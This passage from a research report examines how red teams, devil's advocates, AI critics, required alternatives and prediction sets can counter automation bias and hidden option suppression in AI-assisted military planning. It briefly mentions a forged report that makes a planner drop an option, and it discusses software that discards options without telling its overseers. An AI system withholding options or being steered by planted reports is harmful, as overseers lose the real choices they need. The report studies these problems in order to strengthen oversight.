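| Playing the adversary | Officers play the enemy and try to stop the crossing | Weaknesses in the plan they play against | Better plans that nobody played |
| Criticising assumptions | Analysts ask what must be true for the northern bridge to work | Doubtful facts and estimates, such as the bridge's load limit | Options that the software discarded without telling them |
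| Arguing the opposite | One officer has to argue against the northern bridge | Agreement reached too early, including automation bias | Facts that nobody in the room knows |

The difference matters when someone cites a red team as reassurance. A vendor that advertises a red-teamed planner probably means that engineers attacked the model. Their tests may show that one forged report can make the program drop the southern ford, which is useful to know. But a program can pass every such test and still be unable to propose waiting.

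A critic who sees only the options on the overseer's screen also doesn't see the ones the system left out. In the earlier example of five options, she could correct the system's estimate for scenario B and still endorse plan 1, because the ranking had cut plan 4 from the list she saw.

### Criticism with and without a rival plan

Management researchers have compared two ways to organise disagreement for decades. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises the proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, someone also has to produce a rival plan based on different assumptions, and the group debates both. Richard Cosier, who studied both methods, considered the need to specify an alternative a fundamental difference between them, though he thought groups might get the same benefits without specifying one. The difference is important for option suppression because a group can criticise a recommended plan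 at length without anyone mentioning an alternative.

In the best-known comparison, a laboratory experiment that Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan published in 1986, groups worked on a strategic decision using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. However, the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their decisions more readily, which matters if the same people then have to carry out the plan.

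One explanation is that structured conflict makes better use of what members already know. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with the average of its members' individual work. Groups that used either conflict method did significantly better than their average member, while consensus groups did not.

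Later experiments produced conflicting results about which conflict method is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer to produce a plan. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) found in two experiments with a business game that dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positions than either alternative. Participants also liked it best, contrary to earlier studies.

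The advantage over having no critic is more consistent. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk reviewed the research on devil's advocacy in 1990 and found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk say in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that both methods have outperformed "expert-based" approaches without conflict. An expert-based approach, in which a planner gives one recommendation and nobody criticises it, is much like using a decision-support system that displays a single plan.

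These studies were mostly short exercises, although some of the participants had relevant experience. *The Boundaries Extended* tested experienced managers as well as students, and *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied fast-advancing middle managers involved in strategic planning. None of the participants faced an enemy or had to commit real money.

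### Assigned and sincere dissent

An assigned critic may be less effective than someone who really disagrees, even if both use the same words. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on this. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people shared her preference for a low award. In some conditions, a third person argued for a high award, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The researchers wrote the arguments in advance and kept them identical. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

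Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison of the two, the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. Their own experiment counted and rated the solutions people produced, and compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to believe what she was arguing, and one known to believe the opposite. The sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than any of the three.

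Part of the explanation may be that a sincere objection is itself evidence. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 20% chance that a plan is bad. A major on his staff objects to 60% of bad plans and 10% of good ones, and she objects to this one. The chance that the plan is bad rises to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%.

If he had ordered her to object regardless of what she thought, he would learn nothing from the fact that she objected. The chance would stay at 20% until he had considered her arguments, which he should still do.

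This can't be the whole explanation, because the advocate was less effective than the ordinary dissenter even when people knew she believed her case. The role itself seems to weaken the argument. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the interviewee says that someone who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, and that you can't argue the same way with someone who is pretending. She also says that a single challenge to a unanimous majority can free others to speak, even if the challenger is wrong.

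A headquarters that already has an officer who prefers the ford should therefore let her argue sincerely for it rather than appoint her devil's advocate. It could find her by collecting written opinions before the discussion starts and anyone sees the software's recommendation. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 experiment in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed beforehand. When nobody disagrees, an assigned critic is still probably better than none. The critic's report will be more informative if she is allowed to say that she found nothing seriously wrong.

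### Millennium Challenge 2002

Even a red team that believes in its case and wins may not change the plan. In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, an exercise that involved about 13,500 people and cost around $250 million. It used computer simulation and live troops to test new ways of fighting that relied on superior information and rapid strikes. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the red force, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf.

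Van Riper avoided the electronic communications that the American side expected to intercept, and sent some orders by motorcycle courier. When an American fleet approached, he attacked first with cruise missiles and small boats. The simulation recorded 16 American ships sunk, including an aircraft carrier.

The controllers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. They also restricted the red force's actions, for example by controlling its use of air defences. Van Riper stopped commanding the force in protest and later complained that the organisers had scripted the result and had then claimed that it validated their ideas.

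The organisers had a reasonable case for restarting. They had live troops for only a limited time and needed to test later stages of the campaign, including landings. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that reviving a defeated force on the first day gave the military 13 more days of experiment. General William Kernan, who headed the command, also denied that the exercise was rigged.

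Those reasons justify refloating the ships, but not treating the American victory that followed as a test of the plan, because the controllers had limited the opponent's choices. The command acknowledged in its final report that these limits eventually scripted the outcome. The organisers could have treated the sinking as one result, changed the plan, and let Van Riper attack it again. He had found a serious weakness, but by then the exercise had a schedule and thousands of people were waiting for its next stage.

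### Language models as critics

A language model can criticise a plan at any hour and without the career risk that a human critic may face, but it is less certain that its criticism improves decisions.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested one AI as a critic of another. They asked 350 people, in 120 groups of two or three, to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw a recommendation from a program called RiskComp. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few previous crimes out of its training data. RiskComp was right in 37.5% of the test cases involving such defendants and 62.5% of the others.

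Some groups had no critic. The rest had one of four versions of a critic based on GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. The critic challenged either RiskComp's recommendation or the majority's initial opinion, and it either asked three questions at the start or took part throughout the discussion.

Of the four versions of the AI critic, only the one that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 on a standardised scale (p = 0.047). One result just below 0.05 is rather weak evidence when four versions were compared with no critic. No version significantly changed how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong, and the improvement in accuracy came mainly from the familiar cases. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an AI critic cures automation bias. Chiang and colleagues suggest that a critic with information about RiskComp's training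 data might have helped groups to recognise the unfamiliar cases.

The groups with the most helpful critic rated their own performance lowest. They also found their teammates' information less useful than groups without a critic did. An organisation that chooses a critic by asking staff which one they like could reject the most helpful one. But some of the irritation was deserved, since the critic sometimes repeated itself or asked about information nobody had.

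A newer experiment found a much larger effect, though its AI did more than criticise. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Everyone knew four facts about each candidate, and each member privately knew two more. Each member's information favoured a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by sharing information.

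In some groups, a facilitator based on GPT-5 summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued for an alternative when agreement seemed to be forming too early. It had no access to the candidates' ratings. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6%). They did so in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) when the facilitator wrote to the whole group, and in another 26 of 46 when it wrote to each member privately.

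The experiment can't separate the effect of the devil's advocacy from the effects of the summaries and encouragement. Groups also had to vote unanimously to count as successful, and those with the AI were much more likely to agree unanimously on a candidate, so some of the gain may have come from helping people agree. But groups that shared a facilitator also revealed more private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 out of six compared with 1.7 without AI. This is encouraging for planning, because a captain who hasn't spoken sometimes knows the missing fact.

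Captains may stay silent because they are outranked. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". In one condition, an AI regularly raised its own counterarguments. In another, the junior could also privately send the AI an objection, which it rephrased and posted as its own.

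The AI's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. Passing on juniors' objections increased their participation but made them feel less safe and less satisfied. The study examined how people experienced the discussion, so it doesn't show that either method improved decisions. Still, an anonymous channel may not make junior officers at a headquarters comfortable.

In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant said an AI devil's advocate made disagreeing feel less lonely. Another thought the group might as well save its energy if the decision came out the same. A busy staff will probably also see the critic as wasted effort unless it sometimes finds a real problem.

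*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) points out that earlier work on AI devil's advocates concentrated on tasks with verifiable answers, and extends the idea to design. Campaign plans are closer to design problems because nobody can look up whether a decision, such as choosing the ford, was right.

### Critics that share the planner's errors

The easiest critic to set up is the model that wrote the plan. In the prototype that Noll and McConnell describe, copies of Claude already play the sections of a military staff. Copies can have different instructions and documents, but they share the same training and probably many blind spots.

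Models are particularly poor at correcting themselves within one session. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output, though they could correct the same errors when presented as someone else's work. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) therefore proposed having the model review its work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it.

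Starting a new session may help only a little. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a larger follow-up, re-examined the data after excluding one run with unverifiable records. On a measure that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms, new-session reviews scored 28.6% and same-session reviews 27.1%, which was not a significant difference.

Song then tested models from other companies as reviewers. The test used 30 pieces of computer code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, all apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors in total. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, each in a new session, together found 42.7% of the errors. One such review and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

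That seems to favour a second model, but the combination was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from Google was no better at reviewing the original model's work than the original model itself. Song's paper is a single-author preprint, and the records of the original model's reviews are incomplete, so the result needs repeating. Even the best of these combinations missed more than 40% of the errors, and software documents are easier to check than a military plan.

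Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so using the two best models may not provide much independence.

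Suppose a staff asks two models the same question and investigates only when their answers differ. Suppose also that when the first model is wrong, the second is wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. The staff would then fail to investigate 30% of the first model's errors. If wrong answers matched only by chance, one time in three, the figure would be about 17%.

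Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. If k forecasters have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts leaves

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the original error variance. With three forecasters and a correlation of 0.77, 85% remains. With a correlation of 0.2, which the paper describes as typical of people, only 47% would remain.

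The paper concludes that consulting all three models is only marginally more informative than consulting one. That may be a little too pessimistic, because forecasters can err together without sharing a flaw. If three sensible analysts each give a surprise attack a 10% chance and it happens, all three are wrong in the same direction. Still, an overseer who counts three agreeing models as three independent opinions will be far too confident.

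A critic also needs explicit instructions to criticise. *MMPCBench* (2026) tested whether models that handle text and images would object to flawed inputs without being asked. In about two thirds of cases they carried out the task without objecting, so a staff officer learns very little about a plan when the planning software raises no objection. Results differed much more between model families than between sizes within a family, so a bigger version of the same model may not be a much better critic.

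### What a useful red team needs

Independent data is the best-supported requirement. In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, nobody could identify the best candidate from the shared facts alone. The reviewers of the Minab target had a similar problem because they all relied on one old classification. A different model helps less if it reads the same reports. Yee-Kuang Heng, writing about decisions to go to war, argues that links between agencies and intelligence-sharing partners could help manage automation bias. Those links are a sensible place to look for other data, although Heng does not test his argument.

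A red team also needs to see the discarded options and the reasons for discarding them. This follows from the five-option example, but none of these experiments gave critics a list of rejected plans and measured whether they found a better one. The closest evidence comes from dialectical inquiry, which requires a rival plan and generally outperforms consensus. Red teams should also be free to add options that the software never generated. Showing the overseer several options is a separate remedy, since it changes what the decision-maker can choose from as well as what the critic can examine.

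Practitioners commonly advise bringing in critics before leaders commit to a plan. Millennium Challenge illustrates why, since changing course became difficult once troops and schedules were in place. But the experiments provide little evidence about the best time to bring critics in. Chiang and colleagues found no significant overall difference in accuracy between a critic that spoke only at the start and one that continued throughout. A very early critic may have no definite plan to attack, so a red team could collect its own options at the start and return when the staff has a draft.

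Finally, the decision-maker should reply in writing to the red team's main objections. A commander who has to write "I accept the risk at the bridge because the patrol's report is two days old" has at least considered the report, and someone else can check its date. This recommendation rests on practitioners' judgment, and there is some reason to doubt it. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors. A required reply could also easily become a standard paragraph that staff copy from one plan to the next.

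Armed forces could test these conditions in exercises. They could remove a good plan from the software's list, give some red teams the log of rejected options and others only the final list, and count how many in each group notice the missing plan. They could also vary when the red team starts work and whether the commander has to answer it, to see which of these other conditions make a difference.

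## Requiring alternatives and changing how people review them

A red team may find a better plan, but the commander can choose it only if somebody shows it to him. An organisation can make that happen through required alternatives, a rule that a recommendation must come with real competing options. It can also change how people review a recommendation, for instance by asking them to form a view before they see it. The rule mainly addresses option suppression, while changes to review mostly address automation bias.

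### What a rule on alternatives must specify

A system can easily follow an instruction to "always present alternatives" without giving anyone a real choice. Suppose a planning system recommends crossing a river by the northern bridge at dawn, and lists as alternatives crossing the same bridge twenty minutes later and crossing at the southern ford without artillery. The later crossing is a near-duplicate, because both plans fail if the bridge is unusable. The crossing without artillery is a decoy, because the division has artillery and no sensible commander would leave it behind. In practice, the commander can only approve or refuse the dawn crossing.

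A useful rule has to settle five matters, and a staff or vendor can find an empty way to comply with each of them.

| What the rule must settle | Empty compliance | Test |
|---|---|---|
| How many options | Decoys fill the list | Name plausible conditions in which each alternative would be the best choice |
| How different they are | Near-duplicates | Assume that the recommended plan's weakest assumption is false, and check that an alternative still works |
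| Who generates them | One model writes them all from the same data | Check that someone wrote at least one before seeing the recommendation |
| Whether inaction counts | "Do nothing" appears with only its drawbacks | Check that waiting has the same estimates as the other plans, and a date for reconsidering |
| What record staff keep of dropped options | "Infeasible" is the reason every time | Pick a few dropped options at random and check the reasons |

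Requiring a fixed number of options encourages staff to pad the list. A better rule would probably require them to list every option that would be best under some plausible assumption, up to a limit, and let them state that they found no serious alternative. In the earlier five-plan example, this rule would have replaced plans 2 and 3 with plan 4 and the option of waiting.

Somebody still has to decide which conditions are plausible, and a staff that wants its plan approved will judge the alternatives harshly. Past decisions offer a rough check. If overseers had a 5% chance of preferring an alternative in each decision, the chance that they would choose the recommended option 100 times in a row would be only about 0.6%. Such a streak is a reason to inspect the alternatives, but it does not prove that they are decoys, because the recommendations might be excellent or the overseers might trust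 them too much.

Who generates the options matters because models share many errors, as the research on AI critics showed. The easiest precaution is for an officer to write down one plan before anyone opens the software. The record of dropped options also needs editing, because a busy commander can't use a log of 6,000 rejected plans. He should see the few that came closest to making the list and the most common reasons for rejection, and an auditor can keep the rest.

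Talbert, who described the triage trap, wants doctrine to define when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty, even if this takes longer. He would relax these safeguards for missile defence and drone swarms, where survival depends on seconds, and keep them for deliberate or strategic strikes. The distinction is sensible, but commanders can create time pressure themselves by demanding a thousand strikes in a day. An organisation could guard against this by naming the exempt situations before an operation starts.

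Competing hypotheses and alternative targets also solve different problems. A list of other targets would not have shown the reviewers of the Minab strike that the building was a school, but the hypothesis that it was no longer a military site might have prompted someone to check.

### AI as an option generator

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, propose that AI should generate options for commanders and leave the choice to people. They argue that such a system must never present only one course of action, because a lone option acquires the authority of an order. They cite a 1992 NASA simulator study in which an automatic checklist recommended shutting down one engine although the instruments showed worse damage to the other. Three quarters of those crews shut down the recommended engine, compared with a quarter of the crews who used a paper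 checklist.

French and Lindsay also worry that soldiers who only watch software make ethical decisions may get worse at making them and fail to notice when the system is about to do something wrong. They compare this to celestial navigation, which the US Naval Academy stopped teaching and later restored because the fleet wanted sailors to have a backup for GPS and a way to recognise when it was malfunctioning.

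French and Lindsay think an option generator would help most under stress, when people fix on one detail or believe they have only two choices. They give the example of Haditha in Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005 after a bomb had killed one of their own. According to an analysis they cite, the Marines missed signs that a car was harmless, including that it rode too high to be carrying explosives. A system might have reported that the car was civilian and not heavily loaded, or reminded the Marines that the rules prohibited firing unless someone fired on them. French and Lindsay hope such prompts could work like the rebellious peer in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, whose doubts helped participants resist an authority.

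This is an ethical argument with historical examples, not a tested design. The reminder about the rules is hard to reconcile with the ban on single options because it leaves only one permitted action. The reminder may still be excellent, which suggests that an absolute ban is too strict. French and Lindsay also blame the Vincennes disaster on a misidentification by Aegis, which contradicts the later analysis described above.

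An option generator still acts as a filter, so the proposal depends on tests of whether the options it presents differ from each other and whether it has dropped any. French and Lindsay don't supply these tests.

### How many options to show

Showing an overseer more options makes it more likely that one will suit her, but she has to spend time on each. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) analyses this trade-off for AI shopping assistants. It uses rational inattention, an economic theory in which people decide how much attention to give because attention takes time and effort.

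In their model, a user first describes what she wants. The AI then draws n products from those that her description makes likely, and she picks the best. Her payoff is

match of the best product − λₛ log n − cost of describing her wishes,

where λₛ represents how costly she finds it to search the list. Extra products help because her description leaves some features open. If three features are open and each has three possible levels, covering every combination takes 27 products.

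When the AI samples from what it believes a user might want, the best policy often combines a partial description of her wishes with a list of several products. The ideal list length grows exponentially with the number of product features. Dong and colleagues give 15 products as the best length in an example with 15 features, although the rounded growth rate they quote implies nine or ten. If the AI can adjust how closely its selections follow her description, the best policy for products with many features relies on either the description or the list, whichever takes her less effort. If describing her wishes is easy enough, she should describe them carefully and receive a single recommendation.

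This seems to contradict French and Lindsay, but the shopping assistant has complete information about the products and the same goal as the user, and is uncertain only about what she wants. A commander needs alternatives partly because the system may be wrong about the bridge, and describing his priorities more precisely won't correct that error. The model also assumes that going from 20 options to 40 takes no more attention than going from two to four. That may be true of headphones, but a staff has to test each campaign plan separately.

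A simpler calculation fits planning better. Suppose each option independently has a 30% chance of suiting the overseer, finding a suitable one is worth 100 points, and studying each option subtracts a fixed number of points.

| Options shown | Chance that at least one suits | Net value at 8 points each | Net value at 20 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 22 | 10 |
| 2 | 51% | 35 | 11 |
| 3 | 66% | 42 | 6 |
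| 4 | 76% | 44 | −4 |
| 5 | 83% | 43 | −17 |

Four options are best when studying them takes little time and two when it takes a lot, so the same number cannot suit both a pension committee with a month to decide and a targeting cell with ten minutes. If the options are copies of one another, the chance stays at 30% and adding more wastes time. Removing poor options can also help, as it did for players in Straitouri and colleagues' wildfire game.

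### Prediction sets

A model's own uncertainty can also determine the length of the list. A prediction set contains every answer that the model cannot rule out at a stated confidence. Formally,

P[y ∈ C(x)] ≥ 1 − α,

where x is the case, y the right answer, C(x) the set and α the accepted error rate. With α at 10%, the set contains the right answer in at least 90% of cases on average. When the model is confident the set may contain one answer, and when it is unsure the set is longer.

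The usual method is conformal prediction, which uses past cases whose answers are known. If there are 99 such cases, the program calculates a score for each one by subtracting from one the probability that the model gave the right answer. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as its cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.8, the program lists every answer in a new case that the model gives a probability of more than 20%. In the staff-college trial that Noll and McConnell described, a program using this cut-off would have listed the two enemy plans that Claude rated most likely and left out the other three.

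The guarantee holds for any model, though a poor one will produce long lists. But it requires that new cases resemble the past ones, and an enemy who changes tactics breaks that condition. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so the list may miss the right answer much more often in unusual ones.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial with 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. They worked without help, with the model's three most likely answers, or with a conformal set. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

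People given conformal sets were more accurate than people without help, and more accurate on every task than people given a fixed list of three answers. The fixed list significantly improved accuracy over no help on only two tasks. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the fixed list. When the researchers used a less efficient method that lengthened the average conformal set from 2.5 to 2.8 answers, accuracy fell to 56.9%. None of the lists consistently saved time.

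These results support lists that vary in length over lists with a fixed number of options. They also weaken the case for an absolute ban on single options, because conformal sets helped most when they contained one answer. Cresswell and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance, but the result makes sense, since a set contains one answer when high confidence in that answer is justified.

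The trial also shows a drawback of leaving the choice to people. In the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, and participants would have done better by always choosing it. They couldn't, because the list did not show which answer the model ranked first. Hiding the ranking may protect people from bad recommendations, but it also prevents them from relying on the model when it is more accurate than they are.

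Later work shows why the results won't apply everywhere. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), a preregistered online experiment, notes that sets were much larger for images that were harder for the model. An overseer would therefore get the longest lists in the cases that already need the most work. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found that sets usually helped people but often improved accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others. Adjusting the sets to contain the right answer equally often for every group widened this gap, probably because the groups that were harder for the model then got longer lists.

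The best length also depends on what the person can do with the list. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two kinds of user. An expert verifier recognises the right answer whenever the list contains it, while a guesser picks from the list at random. Suppose a list of five contains the right answer 95% of the time and a list of two contains it 85% of the time. The verifier does better with the longer list, choosing correctly 95% of the time rather than 85%, but the guesser does better with the shorter one, choosing correctly 42.5% of the time rather than 19%. Real overseers fall between these extremes, and an officer who can send a patrol to check the bridge is closer to the verifier than one who can only look at the screen.

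*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds that even in theory there is no single best way for a person to use a prediction set. Conformal prediction suits questions with a fixed set of answers and many past cases, such as identifying a vehicle or predicting whether a borrower will repay, but whole campaign plans have neither. A prediction set also lists what may be true rather than what to do. For example, if the enemy may be following either of two plans, the commander may still have one good response to both.

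### Evidence without a recommendation

Software can also help a person test her own ideas instead of recommending an option. Researchers call this hypothesis-driven support. An officer planning a river crossing could enter "the bridge will hold tanks" and see the reports for and against it.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this approach with word puzzles. They analysed data from 290 British participants, who decided whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. The researchers generated the AI's output in advance with GPT-4, and it was right 70% of the time. Each participant was in one of five conditions: no AI, a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, a recommendation with tools to explore other interpretations, or those tools without a recommendation.

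Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions, but the kinds of mistakes did. The researchers measured this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell cases apart from how much evidence they need before they say yes:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)].

H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, F is the share of false themes she accepts, and Z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means she is better at telling real themes from false ones, and a lower c means she accepts themes on weaker evidence.

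Compared with no AI, a recommendation lowered c by 0.19, a recommendation with tools by 0.21, and a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34. The tools alone lowered it by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. A drop of 0.34 could, for example, move someone with a d′ of 1 from a c of 0.17 to −0.17. If half the themes are real, she would still be right 69% of the time, but she would accept 37% of the false themes instead of 25%. Accuracy alone would not show this change, which would be serious if "yes" meant approving a strike.

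People who had tools for exploring other interpretations still lowered their threshold if they also saw a recommendation, so requiring alternatives beside a highlighted answer may not reduce that answer's influence much. An organisation that wants an independent judgment might have to remove the highlight, at least at first.

A lower threshold isn't always worse, although Benk and Miller call it a "hidden bias". Their participants were cautious at the start, so some may have been rejecting too many real themes. The paper compares each design with no AI rather than hypothesis-driven support directly with recommendations, and the gap between 0.09 and 0.19 is small given the uncertainty in each figure. People who knew more about the puzzles were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their threshold shifted just as much. The study didn't test professional experts.

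Participants took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle with hypothesis-driven support, compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation. Over 100 decisions, the difference adds up to about 33 minutes. A portfolio committee could easily spare that time, but an air defence crew could not.

### Recommendations in emergency medicine

Doctors treating injured children also have to decide quickly, and a study of their decisions is more favourable to recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 doctors and other providers from six US health systems 12 simulated emergencies and a time limit for deciding whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no AI support, in others the display summarised the patient's information as it arrived, and in the rest it also gave recommendations at the end.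 A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as without support. Accuracy with information alone did not differ significantly from accuracy in either of those conditions. Neither kind of support made people slower.

Many participants had already decided by the time the recommendation arrived. When it differed from their decision, some stopped to reconsider. One emergency doctor said the disagreement was useful even when the AI was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A surgeon found it "discomfiting", and another participant was not always sure that changing an answer had been right.

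This rethinking seems to have done more good than harm. Participants changed a wrong answer to the right one 15 times after seeing a correct recommendation, and changed a right answer to a wrong one only twice after seeing an incorrect one. But they also kept a wrong answer 51 times despite seeing a correct recommendation. People who have already decided may resist bad advice partly because they resist advice in general.

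The recommendations themselves may explain less of the improvement than the main result suggests. In the recommendation condition, answers that participants settled on before any recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% when participants had only the information. Part of this gap arises because people who later corrected a mistake moved into the group that answered after the recommendation. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and with 35 participants, some of the improvement could be chance. Mastrianni and colleagues also found no significant effect of whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

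Participants worried that they could lose their colleagues' trust or face legal action if they overruled the system. One surgical trainee thought she might be more afraid to contradict it in a real emergency. A junior officer might be similarly afraid to contradict a targeting system.

### Changing the review

Most changes to review try to make people consider the evidence themselves before they accept advice. The times in this table are rough estimates.

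| Measure | Failure it addresses | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the advice | Automation bias and anchoring | As long as an unaided judgment |
| Hide confidence until commitment | Anchoring on the system's confidence | A few seconds |
| Write a reason | Approval without thought, often from automation bias | About half a minute per decision |
| Use separate people to find and approve | One person's automation bias going unchecked | A handover and a second person's time |
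| Warn that the AI makes errors | Automation bias | A few seconds at the start |

Overseers who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice have something to compare the advice with. Mastrianni and colleagues cite studies in which judging first made people less likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong. In the earlier review formula, this can raise both the share of errors caught and the share of good outputs rejected. They also cite an experiment under time pressure in which people who saw the advice first were faster than those who judged first, and about as accurate.

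The measure therefore works best when there is time to spare and the overseer knows something the system doesn't. Pension fund trustees can each write down a preferred share of equities in a minute. A commander can't draft a whole campaign plan in advance, but he could name his preferred crossing and his main reason for it. If he named the southern ford, the staff would have to explain why it was missing, which could restore it as an option.

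Talbert proposes a lighter version in which the system shows its recommendation but hides its confidence until the analyst has recorded an initial judgment. This may stop an analyst from accepting a target just because the screen shows 94%, but the visible recommendation can still anchor her. She also eventually needs the confidence figure to calibrate her reliance on the system. The measure makes sense only if she can revise her judgment afterwards and the figure is accurate. Hiding confidence also conflicts with prediction sets, whose length reveals it immediately.

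Talbert also wants the decision-maker to state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now. If they can't, authorisation pauses. This should catch approvals that nobody thought about, but it would probably not have caught the Minab error, because "Revolutionary Guard naval facility" is a clear reason, even though it came from an old record. The sentence would be more useful if it had to name one piece of evidence and its date. Talbert accepts that the exercise can become a ritual. At half a minute each, the sentences for 1,000 targets would also take more than eight hours to write.

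Talbert proposes that whoever locates a target with AI should not also authorise the attack. The American military already separates these roles for targets that appear during an operation. A small unit could use a short break or a second check instead. The Minab reviews showed that separating the roles helps only if the approver looks at something new.

The interface affects all of these measures. Talbert notes that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, people will tend to approve. Extra work had a similar effect in the emissions study by Beck and colleagues. Making the two actions equally easy is an obvious early change because it takes almost no time.

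Warnings are the easiest measure to introduce, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested them in three experiments. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, always those with the same 60/40 or 40/60 mix of colours. Participants then judged 25 samples without the AI.

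In the first experiment, 175 students received different descriptions of the AI. Those who read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the samples where it misled them. The rate was 20% for those who read that 80% were correct, and 29% for those who read nothing about its accuracy. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the assisted task. The warning didn't noticeably increase errors on samples where the AI was right, so it had not made people distrust all of the AI's recommendations.

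In the second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, a general warning that AI can be biased or wrong also reduced errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%. But in the third experiment, with 243 people, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned participants made errors on 32% of the misleading samples and unwarned participants on 35%, compared with 4% for people without AI.

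After the AI was switched off, the rates fell to 15% for warned participants and 24% for unwarned ones, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning made participants less likely to copy the AI's mistakes later, because only the unwarned group still did significantly worse than the people who had never used it. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this evidence for a lasting benefit is weak.

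Over 80% of both assisted groups in the third experiment said they had noticed the AI's mistakes, and their average estimates of its error rate were close to the truth, so ignorance of its errors doesn't explain the results. The AI helped slightly on the mirror-image samples, which unassisted people found harder. But over all 60 samples, assisted participants made nearly four errors on average, with or without the warning, while unassisted participants made about two.

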